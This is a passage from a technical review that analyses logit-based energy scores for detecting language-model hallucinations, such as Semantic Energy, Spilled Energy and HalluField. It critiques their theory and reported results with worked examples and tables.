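Training a language model reduces its cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the training text. The loss depends only on probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit at a position does not change it. Training therefore does not directly push the logits to be higher overall for well-known subjects than for obscure ones.

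Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as 30 and 28. They reply that the loss can be split into one part that resembles the loss used in evidence-based training and another that limits the size of the logits. The split is correct, but the parts still add up to the ordinary loss. If the first token is the right one, the parts are 0.644 and −0.517 for logits of 20 and 18, and 0.660 and −0.533 for 30 and 28. The total is 0.127 in both cases, so training does not favor one pair over the other.

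They also offer a proof that training increases the total evidence, the sum of the K largest logits. In the proof, each training step raises the correct token's logit by η × (1 − p), where η is the step size and p is that token's probability. It lowers every other token's logit by η times that other token's probability. These changes add up to zero over the vocabulary, so the mean logit does not change. The sum of the K largest logits rises only because the other logits fall. This widens the gaps between the logits of likely and unlikely tokens, and the probabilities already reflect those gaps.

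### Where the level comes from

Any meaning in the level must therefore come from the model's architecture, its initial weights, regularisation (penalties and limits that keep training stable) or how the optimiser updates the weights.

A model usually computes each token's logit by multiplying its final activations by a vector of weights for that token. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) points out that the mean logit is then the product of the average weight vector and the final activations. The activations depend on the question, so the mean logit can vary between questions and might happen to track how familiar they are to the model.

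With simple training methods, the data doesn't affect the average weight vector. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved that idealised gradient descent leaves this average at its random initial value. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls it towards zero at a rate that doesn't depend on the data. They confirmed this on an image classifier.

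This suggests another explanation for the results with plain energy scores on images. If Liu and colleagues' classifiers had a mean logit near zero, their energies added little information to the softmax probabilities. The energies of −11.19 and −7.11 would fit this. If the mean logit is zero and the nine losing classes have equal logits, these energies correspond to softmax confidences of about 0.99996 and 0.997, which look almost the same only after rounding. The gain over softmax confidence would then come from how the remaining probability is spread among the losing classes, which is information the softmax probabilities retain.

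Language models are different because developers usually train them with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The changes to the weight vectors then no longer cancel out. Stollenwerk and colleagues cite earlier work that traced a common drift of these vectors to Adam. Very large logits can cause rounding errors that disrupt training, so developers limit them in various ways:

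| Method | Effect on the logits | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| z-loss | Penalises the square of the log-partition term | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Soft-capping | Squeezes each logit into a fixed range, by default −30 to 30 | Gemma 2 |
| Centering | Sets the mean logit to zero without changing any probability | Stollenwerk and colleagues' small test models |

In one set of experiments, z-loss and soft-capping kept the mean logit negative, whereas without any such method it grew uncontrollably at high learning rates. The same energy can therefore mean different things in different models. If z-loss pushed the log-partition term to zero, a token's logit would equal its log-probability, and an energy score based on that logit would add no information beyond the log-probability.

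The level of the logits can be changed even after training. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) did this in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* to compress models such as Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5 and BLOOM. They subtracted the same vector from every token's weight vector, which left the predictions unchanged before compression. (Models with soft-capping, such as Gemma 4, need a correction.) The subtraction shifted the logits by an amount that depends on the model's activations, and therefore on the question.

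Such a shift can reverse a detector's ranking without changing the text the model produces or the probabilities it assigns. Suppose the log-partition term is 20 for a right answer and 17 for a wrong one, so the right answer has the lower energy. If the shift lowers the first term by 6 and the second by 1, they become 14 and 16, and the wrong answer now looks safer.

The logit level in a released model may still be related to whether its answers are true, but researchers have to show this separately for each model. They could test it directly by subtracting the mean logit at every position and checking whether the detector gets worse. Ma and colleagues varied the number of tokens and the grader but did not report this test.

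The LogTokU paper warns that the method cannot be used on distilled models, which learn to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities, because their logits no longer reflect the strength of the evidence. But ordinary training also uses a loss that depends only on probabilities, so the same concern applies to other models. A follow-up, *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026), trains a second model to imitate a commercial model whose logits are hidden, then uses the second model's logits as evidence. The level of these logits depends on how the second model was trained, so it is even less clear what that level reveals about the commercial model.

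### Unfamiliar questions and false answers

Even if the level did measure familiarity, it would not reliably show whether an answer is true. A model can correctly answer a question unlike any in its training data, and it can repeat a misconception that is common in that data. If many websites wrongly give the minor painter's birth year as 1871, that answer would look familiar. An energy score has a better chance of flagging the error if the training data contains almost nothing about him and the model guesses a typical year.

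Research on image classifiers has long treated detecting misclassified images and detecting unfamiliar ones as separate problems. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tested softmax confidence on each separately. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods better at spotting unfamiliar images were not necessarily better at spotting errors on familiar ones, and that none consistently beat softmax confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) ran a large comparison covering both problems and also found that softmax confidence did best overall.

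There is similar evidence for language models. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tested whether hallucinations could be detected from how often the wording of a question or answer appears in the training data. For questions answered from memory, the frequency of the question's wording detected hallucinations with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Token log-probabilities did better than any measure of frequency, and answers with very common wording were often hallucinated.

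## August 2025: Semantic Energy

LogTokU scores a single answer and does not check whether the model would give the same answer again. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), by several of the LogTokU researchers and a group at the Chinese company Baidu, combines raw logits with the sampling and clustering of semantic entropy. Its motivating example is a model that answers two questions five times each, one on a subject that appeared often in its training data and one on a subject that rarely did. For each question, all five answers agree in meaning, so semantic entropy is zero, even if the answers about the less familiar subject are wrong. If the logits are lower for that subject, a score based on them could distinguish the two questions.

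### How the score works

1. The software samples several answers and records the logit of each token the model chose.
2. It groups the answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy.
3. For each answer, it averages the logits of the tokens and reverses the sign. The result is the energy of the answer.
4. For each cluster, it adds up the energies of the answers and divides by the number of all sampled answers, including those in other clusters.

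energy of an answer = −(sum of the logits of its tokens) / (number of its tokens)

Semantic Energy of a cluster = (sum of the energies of its answers) / (number of all sampled answers)

Each answer gets the score of its cluster, and a lower score means the answer looks more reliable. Two answers to the same question can therefore get different scores, whereas semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question.

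Suppose a model answers "Canberra" five times when asked for the capital of Australia, with a mean logit of 22. It also gives the minor painter's birth year as 1871 five times, with a mean logit of 17. The scores are 5 × (−22) / 5 = −22 and 5 × (−17) / 5 = −17. Semantic entropy is 0 for both answers, but the wrong year's higher score makes it look more suspect than the right capital.

If the token probabilities are close to one in both cases, nearly all of this difference of 5 comes from the log-partition term. The example works only if that term is higher for facts the model has learned, and training does not ensure that it is.

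The method costs about as much as semantic entropy, because it needs the same samples and the same comparisons between them.

### The analogy with physics

Ma and colleagues justify the formula with the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability that a physical system is in a particular state:

p(state) = exp(−energy / kT) / Z

T is the temperature, k is a constant, and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−energy / kT) over all possible states. If the energy of a token is its negative logit and kT is 1, this formula is the same as softmax, and ln Z is the log-partition term. (Because kT is fixed at 1, the software should record the logits before it divides them by the sampling temperature.)

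Up to this point, the analogy is exact. But a model calculates Z only over the tokens in its own vocabulary. Ma and colleagues argue that a realistic probability would use a sum over every possible next token in the real world, which nobody can compute. They assume that this larger sum is the same at every position, which gives:

ln(realistic probability) = logit − constant

Ranking tokens by their logits would then rank them by their realistic probabilities. But the detector compares answers to different questions, so the constant must also be the same for every question, and nothing in the model or its training guarantees this. It is also unclear which tokens the vocabulary is supposed to lack, since the tokens of most current models can spell out any text.

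The argument needs the model's own partition function to vary while the other sum stays fixed. If the model's partition function were constant, each logit would equal the log-probability plus a fixed number, and in single-cluster cases the score would rank answers exactly as their length-normalised probabilities do.

The comparison with physics is also loose because Semantic Energy compares energies across questions. In physics, a system is more likely to be in a low-energy state than a high-energy one, and adding the same amount to all its energies leaves these probabilities unchanged. Different questions are like different systems, whose energies may be measured from different zeros.

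Semantic Energy also combines answers differently from semantic entropy. Semantic entropy adds the probabilities of the answers in a cluster, just as the probability that a system is in either of two states is the sum of their probabilities. Semantic Energy adds energies, which corresponds to multiplying probabilities, as if calculating how likely the model is to give all the answers in the cluster one after another. The score may still work in practice, but the physics doesn't explain why it should.

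### How cluster size enters the score

The formula can be rewritten as a product:

Semantic Energy of a cluster = −(share of all answers in the cluster) × (mean logit of its answers)

The mean logit here is the average of the answers' mean logits. The share is the number that discrete semantic entropy uses as a cluster's probability. The score therefore depends directly on agreement between answers as well as on the logits.

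Suppose three of five answers are 1871 and two are 1869, each with a mean logit of 20. The table shows the effect of subtracting 30 from every logit, which leaves all probabilities unchanged.

| | 1871 (three answers) | 1869 (two answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit 20 | −12 | −8 |
| Mean logit −10 | +6 | +4 |

In the first row, the larger cluster has the lower energy and looks more reliable. In the second row, the order reverses because its larger share multiplies a positive number.

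Adding the same constant to the logits for every question shifts all ordinary energy scores by the same amount, as *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) shows for classifiers, so their order stays the same. Semantic Energy multiplies the constant by the cluster's share, so the same shift can change the order.

A shift of 30 is extreme, but logits can be negative in practice. If training pushes the log-partition term to zero, as z-loss tends to do, every logit is close to a log-probability and so cannot be much above zero. With a mean logit of −0.1, the cluster of three answers would score 0.06 and the cluster of two 0.04, so the formula would rank the minority answer higher. Anyone using Semantic Energy on such a model would have to change the formula.

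The overall level of the logits also determines how much agreement counts when comparing answers to different questions. Four agreeing answers out of five with a mean logit of 22 score −17.6, slightly better than the −17 for five out of five with a mean logit of 17. If all logits were 20 higher, the scores would be −33.6 and −37, and the unanimous answer would look more reliable.

### Results on two models

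Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, which has 21 billion but uses only some of them for each token. They took the questions from TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. The table also shows the share of wrong answers each detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the right ones.

| Model and dataset | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, Semantic Energy | Wrong answers accepted, semantic entropy | Wrong answers accepted, Semantic Energy |
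|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 79.1% | 74.7% |
| ERNIE, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 70.9% | 65.0% |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 69.9% | 63.7% |

Semantic Energy had the higher AUROC in all four tests, by 0.028 to 0.059. When set to keep nearly all the right answers, it still lets through roughly two thirds to three quarters of the wrong ones.

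The paper does not state how many answers the researchers sampled per question, at what temperature, or how they decided which answers were correct. The number of samples and the temperature affect which questions end up with a single cluster.

### Results when all answers agree

In a second analysis, Ma and colleagues kept only the single-cluster cases. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these, so it ties every right answer with every wrong one and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

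| Model and dataset | Share of answers that were wrong | AUROC, Semantic Energy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Chinese SimpleQA | 44.2% | 0.667 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 24.9% | 0.621 | 86.9% |
| ERNIE, Chinese SimpleQA | 23.0% | 0.589 | 88.4% |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 14.1% | 0.658 | 83.4% |

The first column shows how often a model's answers to a question were wrong when they all agreed. For Qwen3 on Chinese SimpleQA, the share was 44%, which is evidently the basis for the paper's statement that nearly half of such answers are wrong in some datasets. In the other three tests, it was between 14% and 25%.

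The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of more than 13%, also comes from this analysis. It is the average difference between Semantic Energy's AUROC and 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. The four AUROCs average 0.63.

Breaking these ties may be enough to explain the better overall results. Suppose 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones come from single-cluster questions. Semantic entropy then gives both answers the same score in 40% of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer (0.8 × 0.5). AUROC counts each tie as half correct, so if Semantic Energy orders 62% of those pairs correctly, the overall AUROC rises by 0.4 × (0.62 − 0.5) = 0.048. The actual gain for Qwen3 on TriviaQA was 0.052. We can't check this explanation because the paper doesn't report how many questions had a single cluster, but the overall gains don't show that Semantic Energy is better than semantic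 entropy when the answers disagree.

### Thinking mode and the role of clusters

Ma and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on Chinese SimpleQA in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They scored only the final answers. Semantic Energy again did better than semantic entropy, although the paper shows this result only in a figure.

It is less clear what the logits measure in this mode. If the reasoning has already arrived at 1871, the final answer mostly repeats it, so high logits may show only that the year is easy to predict once it has been written. Any uncertainty about the year may be in the discarded reasoning text.

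Another test compared the full score with the energy of a single answer, without clustering. The method uses clusters because answers with the same meaning can have different energies. "1871" and "He was born in 1871" give the same year, but the second answer's energy also averages in the logits of four words that don't specify the year. The clustered score did better on both datasets, again according to a figure.

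However, clustering in this test both averages out differences in wording and brings in the share of answers that agree, which is a good detector of errors by itself. The share may affect the score more. With five samples, it ranges from 0.2 to 1, so if mean logits range only from 17 to 22, most of the variation in the score comes from the share. Scoring each answer by the share alone would have shown how much the logits contribute on questions where the answers disagree.

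### Would answer probability do as well?

Single-cluster cases are a cleaner test of the logits, because the cluster's share is always 1. But the main tables compare Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy, which can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones in these cases, so any score with some relation to correctness would beat it. The natural comparison is with the average log-probability of the tokens, which the software could record along with the logits with almost no extra computation.

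When a model gives the same answer in every sample, the answer's probability may well be informative. The model can do this even if the probability is only 0.9, and such answers are probably wrong more often than those with a probability of 0.999.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *From Tokens to Semantics*. The team, at the bank BNY, tested detectors on seven datasets with four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. One of their scores, which uses only token probabilities, averages the entropy over the most likely tokens across all the sampled answers, then adds a measure of how much the answers' average log-probabilities vary.

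In single-cluster cases, the median of this score was higher for hallucinated answers than for non-hallucinated ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers scored below the non-hallucinated median. A useless score would put about 50% there, so probabilities separated the two groups fairly well on some datasets and not at all on others.

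Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their text embeddings, which could put two answers in one cluster even if they differ in a date or an amount. Some of the agreement in this study may therefore not have been real, and token probabilities would then reflect a disagreement that the clustering had hidden. They also did not test Semantic Energy, because it needs more access than the commercial models allow.

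Answer probability had an average AUROC of 0.56 in Tan and colleagues' test on self-consistent errors. This isn't comparable with Semantic Energy's 0.63, because their test did not require the right answers to be unanimous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) compared the two methods on questions of all kinds. With Qwen3-14B, Semantic Energy did slightly better than answer probability on TriviaQA and clearly worse on AmbigQA, a set of often ambiguous questions.

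*CalArena* (2026) compared methods for calibrating image classifiers, which means adjusting a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. Giving these methods raw logits instead of probabilities brought no general advantage, and one method did much worse with logits. Language models may differ from classifiers in this respect, but the result is a reason not to assume that the extra number in the logits is useful.

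### Does entropy measure randomness and energy ignorance?

Like the LogTokU paper, *Semantic Energy* distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Ma and colleagues claim that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty and that energy captures epistemic uncertainty.

The claim about semantic entropy is too strong. When a model confabulates a different birth year for the painter each time, the answers vary because the model lacks the information, not because the date is random. Semantic entropy detects this kind of gap well.

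Energy also reflects more than a model's ignorance, because the number of acceptable answers to a question affects the size of the clusters. In the earlier example of naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, if a model names each faction in five of ten answers, with a mean logit of 20, both clusters score −10. These two right answers therefore look less reliable than the wrong year, 1871, which scored −17 when all five answers gave it.

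*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) argues for using the energy of a classifier's logits to measure epistemic uncertainty. But it describes energy more broadly, as something that should be high for ambiguous inputs as well as for hard or unfamiliar ones.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues collected data that allow a more direct check. If entropy measured randomness and energy measured ignorance, entropy should be better at identifying questions with several plausible answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about equally poor at this:

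| Dataset | AUROC for ambiguity, semantic entropy | AUROC for ambiguity, Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| NCQA (yes/no questions with conflicting evidence) | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Ambiguity also made both scores worse at predicting errors, by the same amount. The researchers trained a small network to predict errors from each score, then measured how well those predictions could be used to discard wrong answers, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For the same model on AmbigQA, Semantic Energy and semantic entropy both achieved 0.68 on unambiguous questions and 0.46 on ambiguous ones. A score that measured only the model's ignorance should have performed better on the ambiguous questions.

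A deeper problem is that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the context, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods. For example, two classes may overlap when a classifier sees only one feature, which makes the uncertainty look irreducible, but a second feature may separate them.

The survey also gives the standard Bayesian way of splitting uncertainty, which considers all the models that would be plausible given the training data:

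total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement between the models

Suppose there are two equally plausible models. If both assign 1871 and 1869 a probability of 0.5 each, the total entropy is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns a probability of 1 to 1871 and the other assigns a probability of 1 to 1869, the total is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic.

Ma and colleagues start from this Bayesian view. They write a token's probability as an average over all plausible settings of the model's parameters, then use a single model because the others are not available. But one model's logits do not directly measure how much it would disagree with the others. The logits might still correlate with that disagreement, for instance if they tend to be lower on unfamiliar subjects, but the paper does not test this.

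Ma and colleagues also argue that entropy is reliable only if the model has seen all possible answers in training and has learned their distribution without bias, and they correctly note that neither condition holds. However, the logits come from the same training as the probabilities, so the objection applies to logits too.

### Scale and shift

Ma and colleagues end the paper by cautioning that logits "are not strictly equivalent to energy", because the cross-entropy loss used in training is "invariant to the scale of the logits". In their view, logits behave like energies only because of how developers initialise and regularise the network.

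The loss is in fact invariant to a shift, not to a change of scale. The logits from the Canberra example show the difference.

| Logits for "Canberra", "Sydney", "Melbourne" | Loss if "Canberra" comes next | Loss if "Sydney" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 5 | 0.019 | 4.02 |
| 24, 20, 17 (12 added to each) | 0.019 | 4.02 |
| 24, 16, 10 (each doubled) | 0.0003 | 8.00 |

Doubling the logits makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss when its first choice is right and raises it when another token comes next. Training therefore controls the scale of the logits. It doesn't control their overall level, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

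Ma and colleagues may have used "scale" to mean this level, in which case their caveat is correct. The caveat is also serious, because Semantic Energy relies on the level whenever the answers agree and their token probabilities are close to one. Ma and colleagues suggest that overcoming the problem may require training models differently, so that their logits reflect gaps in their knowledge.

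## 2025 to 2026: Other energy scores on logits

Semantic Energy compares logits across different questions, so it depends on the logits' overall level, which training does not fix. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) instead compares logits at two neighbouring positions in the same answer. Its score needs only one answer and no clustering or training.

### How spilled energy works

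By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the next token is a fraction:

p(token, given the text before it) = p(text including the token) / p(text before the token)

Softmax is also a fraction, with the exponential of the chosen token's logit at the top and the sum of all exponentials at the bottom. Minut and colleagues match the two fractions part by part. The top of the softmax fraction then stands for the text including the token, and the bottom for the text before it. Once the model has added the token, the text including it becomes the text before the next token, so it should reappear at the bottom of the next softmax fraction. On this reading, the model computes the same quantity twice, and the two values should be equal. The score is the gap between them:

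logit energy = −(logit of the chosen token)

marginal energy = −(log-partition term at the next step)

spilled energy = logit energy − marginal energy = log-partition term at the next step − logit of the chosen token

In the earlier example, the logits were 12 for "Canberra" and 8 for "Sydney". Suppose the log-partition term at the next step is 13 after "Canberra" and 12.5 after "Sydney".

| Chosen token | Its logit | Log-partition term at the next step | Spilled energy |
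|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Sydney | 8 | 12.5 | 4.5 |

The wrong answer has the higher score, which marks it as more suspect. As with Semantic Energy, the software should read the logits before temperature scaling. At a very high temperature, all scaled logits approach zero, and every token's spilled energy approaches the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 11.5 for 100,000 tokens.

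The paper prints the definition in two forms that are supposed to be equal but have opposite signs. The form above follows from the paper's definitions of the two energies and fits the finding that wrong sums score higher than right ones. The other form would give −1 for "Canberra" and −4.5 for "Sydney". In their conference slides, Minut and colleagues use this second form but still treat a large value as a sign of hallucination.

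### Finding the answer inside the sentence

Spilled energy can be high in a correct answer. Minut and colleagues found that it produces false alarms after a comma or full stop and at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are plausible. They therefore score only the exact answer tokens, such as "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome."

For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the software searches the answer for the label. For open questions, a second model, Mistral 7B Instruct, copies the short answer out of the long one, with up to five retries. If every attempt fails, the researchers leave the answer out of the test. For answers written by Mistral Instruct, extraction succeeded 87% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset.

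With this step, spilled energy reached an average AUROC of 0.73 across four models and nine benchmarks. The paper reports a 24% improvement from the step but does not make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. The average without the step would have been about 0.49 if it means percentage points, or about 0.59 if it means a relative gain.

An answer often has several tokens, so their scores must be combined, and min pooling does this by taking the lowest. Suppose the painter's birth year consists of the tokens "18" and "71", with spilled energies of 0.2 and 3.5. Min pooling gives 0.2, the score of the predictable "18", and misses the uncertainty about "71". With the opposite sign, the scores are −0.2 and −3.5, and min pooling picks the uncertain token. The opposite sign makes more sense, and the paper may well use it on the benchmarks, because the benchmark plots show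 scores from about −50 to 0, while the arithmetic plots run from about −1 to 7.

### Results on nine benchmarks

Minut and colleagues count any error as a hallucination. Five of their nine benchmarks consist of factual questions (TriviaQA, Movies, and HotpotQA in two versions) or mathematics problems (Math). The other four test whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande and Winobias), judge whether one sentence entails another (MNLI), and tell positive from negative film reviews (IMDB). The main models were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. The table shows the average AUROC over the nine benchmarks.

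| Score | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spilled energy, min pooling | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.775 |
| Marginal energy, min pooling | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.772 | 0.711 |
| Logit confidence, max pooling | 0.569 | 0.546 | 0.495 | 0.634 |
| Self-evaluation, P(True) | 0.549 | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.559 |
| Trained probes | 0.628 | 0.642 | 0.621 | 0.656 |

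Spilled energy did best on three of the four models, and marginal energy did best on the fourth. On two smaller instruction-tuned models, spilled energy averaged higher than marginal energy with max pooling for Gemma 4B (0.759 to 0.733) but lower for Gemma 1B (0.687 to 0.728). A third score, which multiplies spilled energy by the size of the marginal energy, did worse than spilled energy alone on all six models.

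Spilled energy's scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For the four main models, they ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 on TriviaQA, from 0.43 to 0.60 on IMDB, and from 0.48 to 0.55 on Winogrande, which is about as good as guessing. On MNLI, the score reached 0.9997 for the base Llama model. A result this close to perfect suggests that the right and wrong answers differed in some simple way, perhaps in format. Without MNLI, that model's average falls from 0.687 to 0.648.

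The figures for trained probes average over nine training sets, most of which bear little resemblance to the test set. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, probes averaged 0.86 when the researchers trained and tested them on the same benchmark, and 0.61 otherwise. Spilled energy scored 0.73, but the same-benchmark probes beat it on only five of the nine benchmarks. Probes transferred better between similar tasks. For example, one trained on HotpotQA scored 0.78 on TriviaQA. Spilled energy is therefore most useful to someone who has no labeled examples similar to the questions being checked.

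The comparison with logit confidence is weaker than it looks because the main table uses max pooling for logits and min pooling for spilled energy. The appendix reports min-pooled logits for only one model, the base Llama. On that model, they outperformed spilled energy, averaging 0.726 against 0.687 and scoring higher on six of the nine benchmarks.

There is a related problem on IMDB, where the AUROCs for min and max pooling add up to exactly 1 wherever the paper reports both for the same score. For marginal energy on the instruction-tuned Llama model, they are 0.144 and 0.856. If an answer is a single token such as "positive", both pooling methods return the same number, so their AUROCs should be equal. The researchers apparently reversed the direction of the score between the two methods, counting high values as suspect in one and low values in the other. Choosing a pooling method then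 also means choosing a direction, and they compared the methods on the same benchmarks they report. A user with a new kind of question would not know which direction to use.

Instruction tuning improved the detection score of spilled energy for both model families, by 0.045 for Llama and 0.036 for Mistral. Minut and colleagues contrast this with logit confidence, whose score fell from 0.569 to 0.546 for Llama, and suggest that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. But for Mistral, the logit confidence score rose by a larger amount, from 0.495 to 0.634.

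### The arithmetic test

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers gave models sums of 13-digit numbers with either the right result or a wrong one. They made each wrong result by adding a random number to the right one. This number was from 1,000 to 10,000 in the easy version, 100 to 1,000 in the medium one and 1 to 10 in the hard one. According to the paper's plots, spilled energy separated right from wrong results well in all three versions for Llama 3, Qwen3 8B and Mistral. Its advantage over logits was largest in the hard version.

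However, the researchers wrote the wrong results themselves. A model that can do the sum gives the altered digits a low probability, so a detector only has to flag an unlikely token. In a self-consistent error, the model produces the wrong answer itself and gives it a high probability. The test therefore does not show whether spilled energy detects such errors.

The paper's individual examples have the same limitation. Spilled energy easily flags "Sydney" as the capital of Italy and Pablo Escobar as the painter of the Mona Lisa. Its failures include Buzz Aldrin as the first person on the moon and AB positive as the universal donor. Both are plausible mistakes, since Aldrin was the second person on the moon and AB positive is the universal recipient.

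### Should the two energies match?

Correct language modelling does not require the two energies to be equal, although Minut and colleagues argue that it does. They acknowledge that neither a model's architecture nor its training loss forces them to be equal. Training affects only the value of the softmax fraction, which doesn't determine the fraction's top and bottom, since 1/2 and 3/6 are the same number. A model could therefore assign perfect probabilities and still have any amount of spilled energy. The paper's appendix proves that the top and bottom of one softmax fraction share a normalising constant when both are read as probabilities of text, but this proof covers only a single step, while the score compares energies from two steps.

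Exact equality would be impractical because the log-partition term would have to fall by −ln p after every token, where p is the token's probability. If it fell by 1 per token on average, it would drop by 1,000 over a text of 1,000 tokens. Gemma 2 can't produce a drop that large because soft-capping keeps its logits between −30 and 30.

The blog post *What does a language model model?* is about whether a next-token logit tracks the probability of the token given the text so far or the joint probability of the whole text. It disagrees with the interpretation of Minut and colleagues, who need the logit to track the joint probability. A logit cannot do this exactly in long texts.

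A score can still work if its derivation is wrong. Splitting the logit into log-probability and log-partition term shows what spilled energy measures:

spilled energy = −ln p(token) + (log-partition term at the next step − log-partition term at this step)

For "Canberra", the log-partition term at the first step is 12.019, so the score of 1 consists of 0.019 from the probability and 0.981 from the change in the log-partition term. For "Sydney", the score of 4.5 consists of 4.019 from the probability and 0.481 from the change in the log-partition term. The probabilities alone would put the scores 4 apart, but the changes in the log-partition term narrow the gap to 3.5. In this example, the probabilities separate the answers better by themselves, and a detector can use them without any theory about energy.

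The second part depends on a free offset in the logits at each position. Adding the same constant to the logits at every position would not affect it, which is an advantage over Semantic Energy. But adding 4 to all logits only at the position after "Canberra" would raise the score for "Canberra" from 1 to 5, above the 4.5 for "Sydney", without changing any probability.

When a model gives 1871 every time with a probability close to one, the first part is close to zero, and the second, the change in the log-partition term, makes up almost the whole score. Spilled energy can then detect the error only if this change happens to be related to truth. The results for marginal energy suggest that the log-partition term carries information in the models tested. However, with min pooling on the instruction-tuned Llama model, marginal energy had an AUROC of 0.98 on HotpotQA with supporting text and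 0.14 on IMDB, so the relation reversed between the two tasks.

Minut and colleagues do not compare their score with −ln p of the same tokens. That comparison would be the most informative one because it would show how much the change in the log-partition term adds. They also did not separate errors that a model repeats from other errors in their tests.

### HalluField: energy across temperatures

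In *HalluField*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's answers change as the sampling temperature rises. They based their method on thermodynamics, where a system is stable if small disturbances don't push it into another state.

Their energy is not a raw-logit score. The energy of an answer is the sum of −ln p over its tokens, so adding a constant to the logits has no effect on it. The entropy of an answer is the sum of its token entropies. The method works as follows:

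1. The model answers the question at its normal temperature. This is the answer to check.
2. The software samples 50 answers at each of several temperatures, typically 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. For each temperature T, it computes three changes. ΔB is the change in the original answer's energy when the temperature becomes T. ΔP compares the energy of new answers that differ from the original with the original's energy. ΔH does the same for entropy.
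4. It adds up the changes with different weights.

HalluField score = sum over temperatures of ( T × ΔB + ΔP / T² + ΔH / T² )

If the original answer is too unlikely to reappear at temperature T, ΔB uses the average energy of the new answers instead of the original's. Vu and colleagues chose the weights rather than deriving them from physics, after finding that ΔB detected errors better at high temperatures and ΔP at low ones.

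The paper's main text and appendix conflict on whether hallucinated answers have low or high scores. According to the main text, a hallucinated answer already has high energy, so raising the temperature should change it little and the score should be low. Two examples fit this account. With the three Canberra logits, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the energy of "Canberra" from 0.019 to 0.153. If a model is evenly split between only two years, the energy stays at 0.693 at any temperature. But in the appendix's experiments, all three changes were higher for hallucinated answers, although Vu and colleagues present this as support for their hypothesis.

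The experiments covered nine models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, using 500 questions each from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions. The HalluFieldSE variant adds twice the semantic entropy to the score. The table gives the average AUROC over the 36 combinations of model and dataset.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| HalluFieldSE | 0.798 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.782 |
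| Semantic entropy | 0.779 |
| HalluField | 0.776 |

HalluField alone was no better than semantic entropy on average, but adding it to semantic entropy raised the AUROC by about 0.02. This small gain suggests that the two scores catch partly different errors.

Vu and colleagues emphasise that HalluField takes about 0.0001 seconds per question, compared with about 41 seconds for semantic entropy. These figures exclude the time needed to generate the answers, which is large for both methods. They also make semantic entropy look slower than it usually is, because the researchers gave it about as many samples as HalluField. With three temperatures, that means 150 answers and up to 11,175 comparisons between pairs, while ten answers require at most 45.

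Raising the temperature might expose some errors that a model repeats at its normal temperature. Suppose the logit of 1871 is 6 higher than that of its only rival. The probability of 1871 is 0.998 at temperature 1, so ten samples would almost always agree, but it falls to 0.88 at temperature 3. If the gap is 12, the probability at temperature 3 is still 0.98. The higher temperature magnifies a difference in confidence already present in the original probabilities, so it helps only if the model's wrong answers have smaller gaps than its right ones. The paper does not report results for cases where all the samples fall into one cluster.

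### Raw and normalised scores side by side

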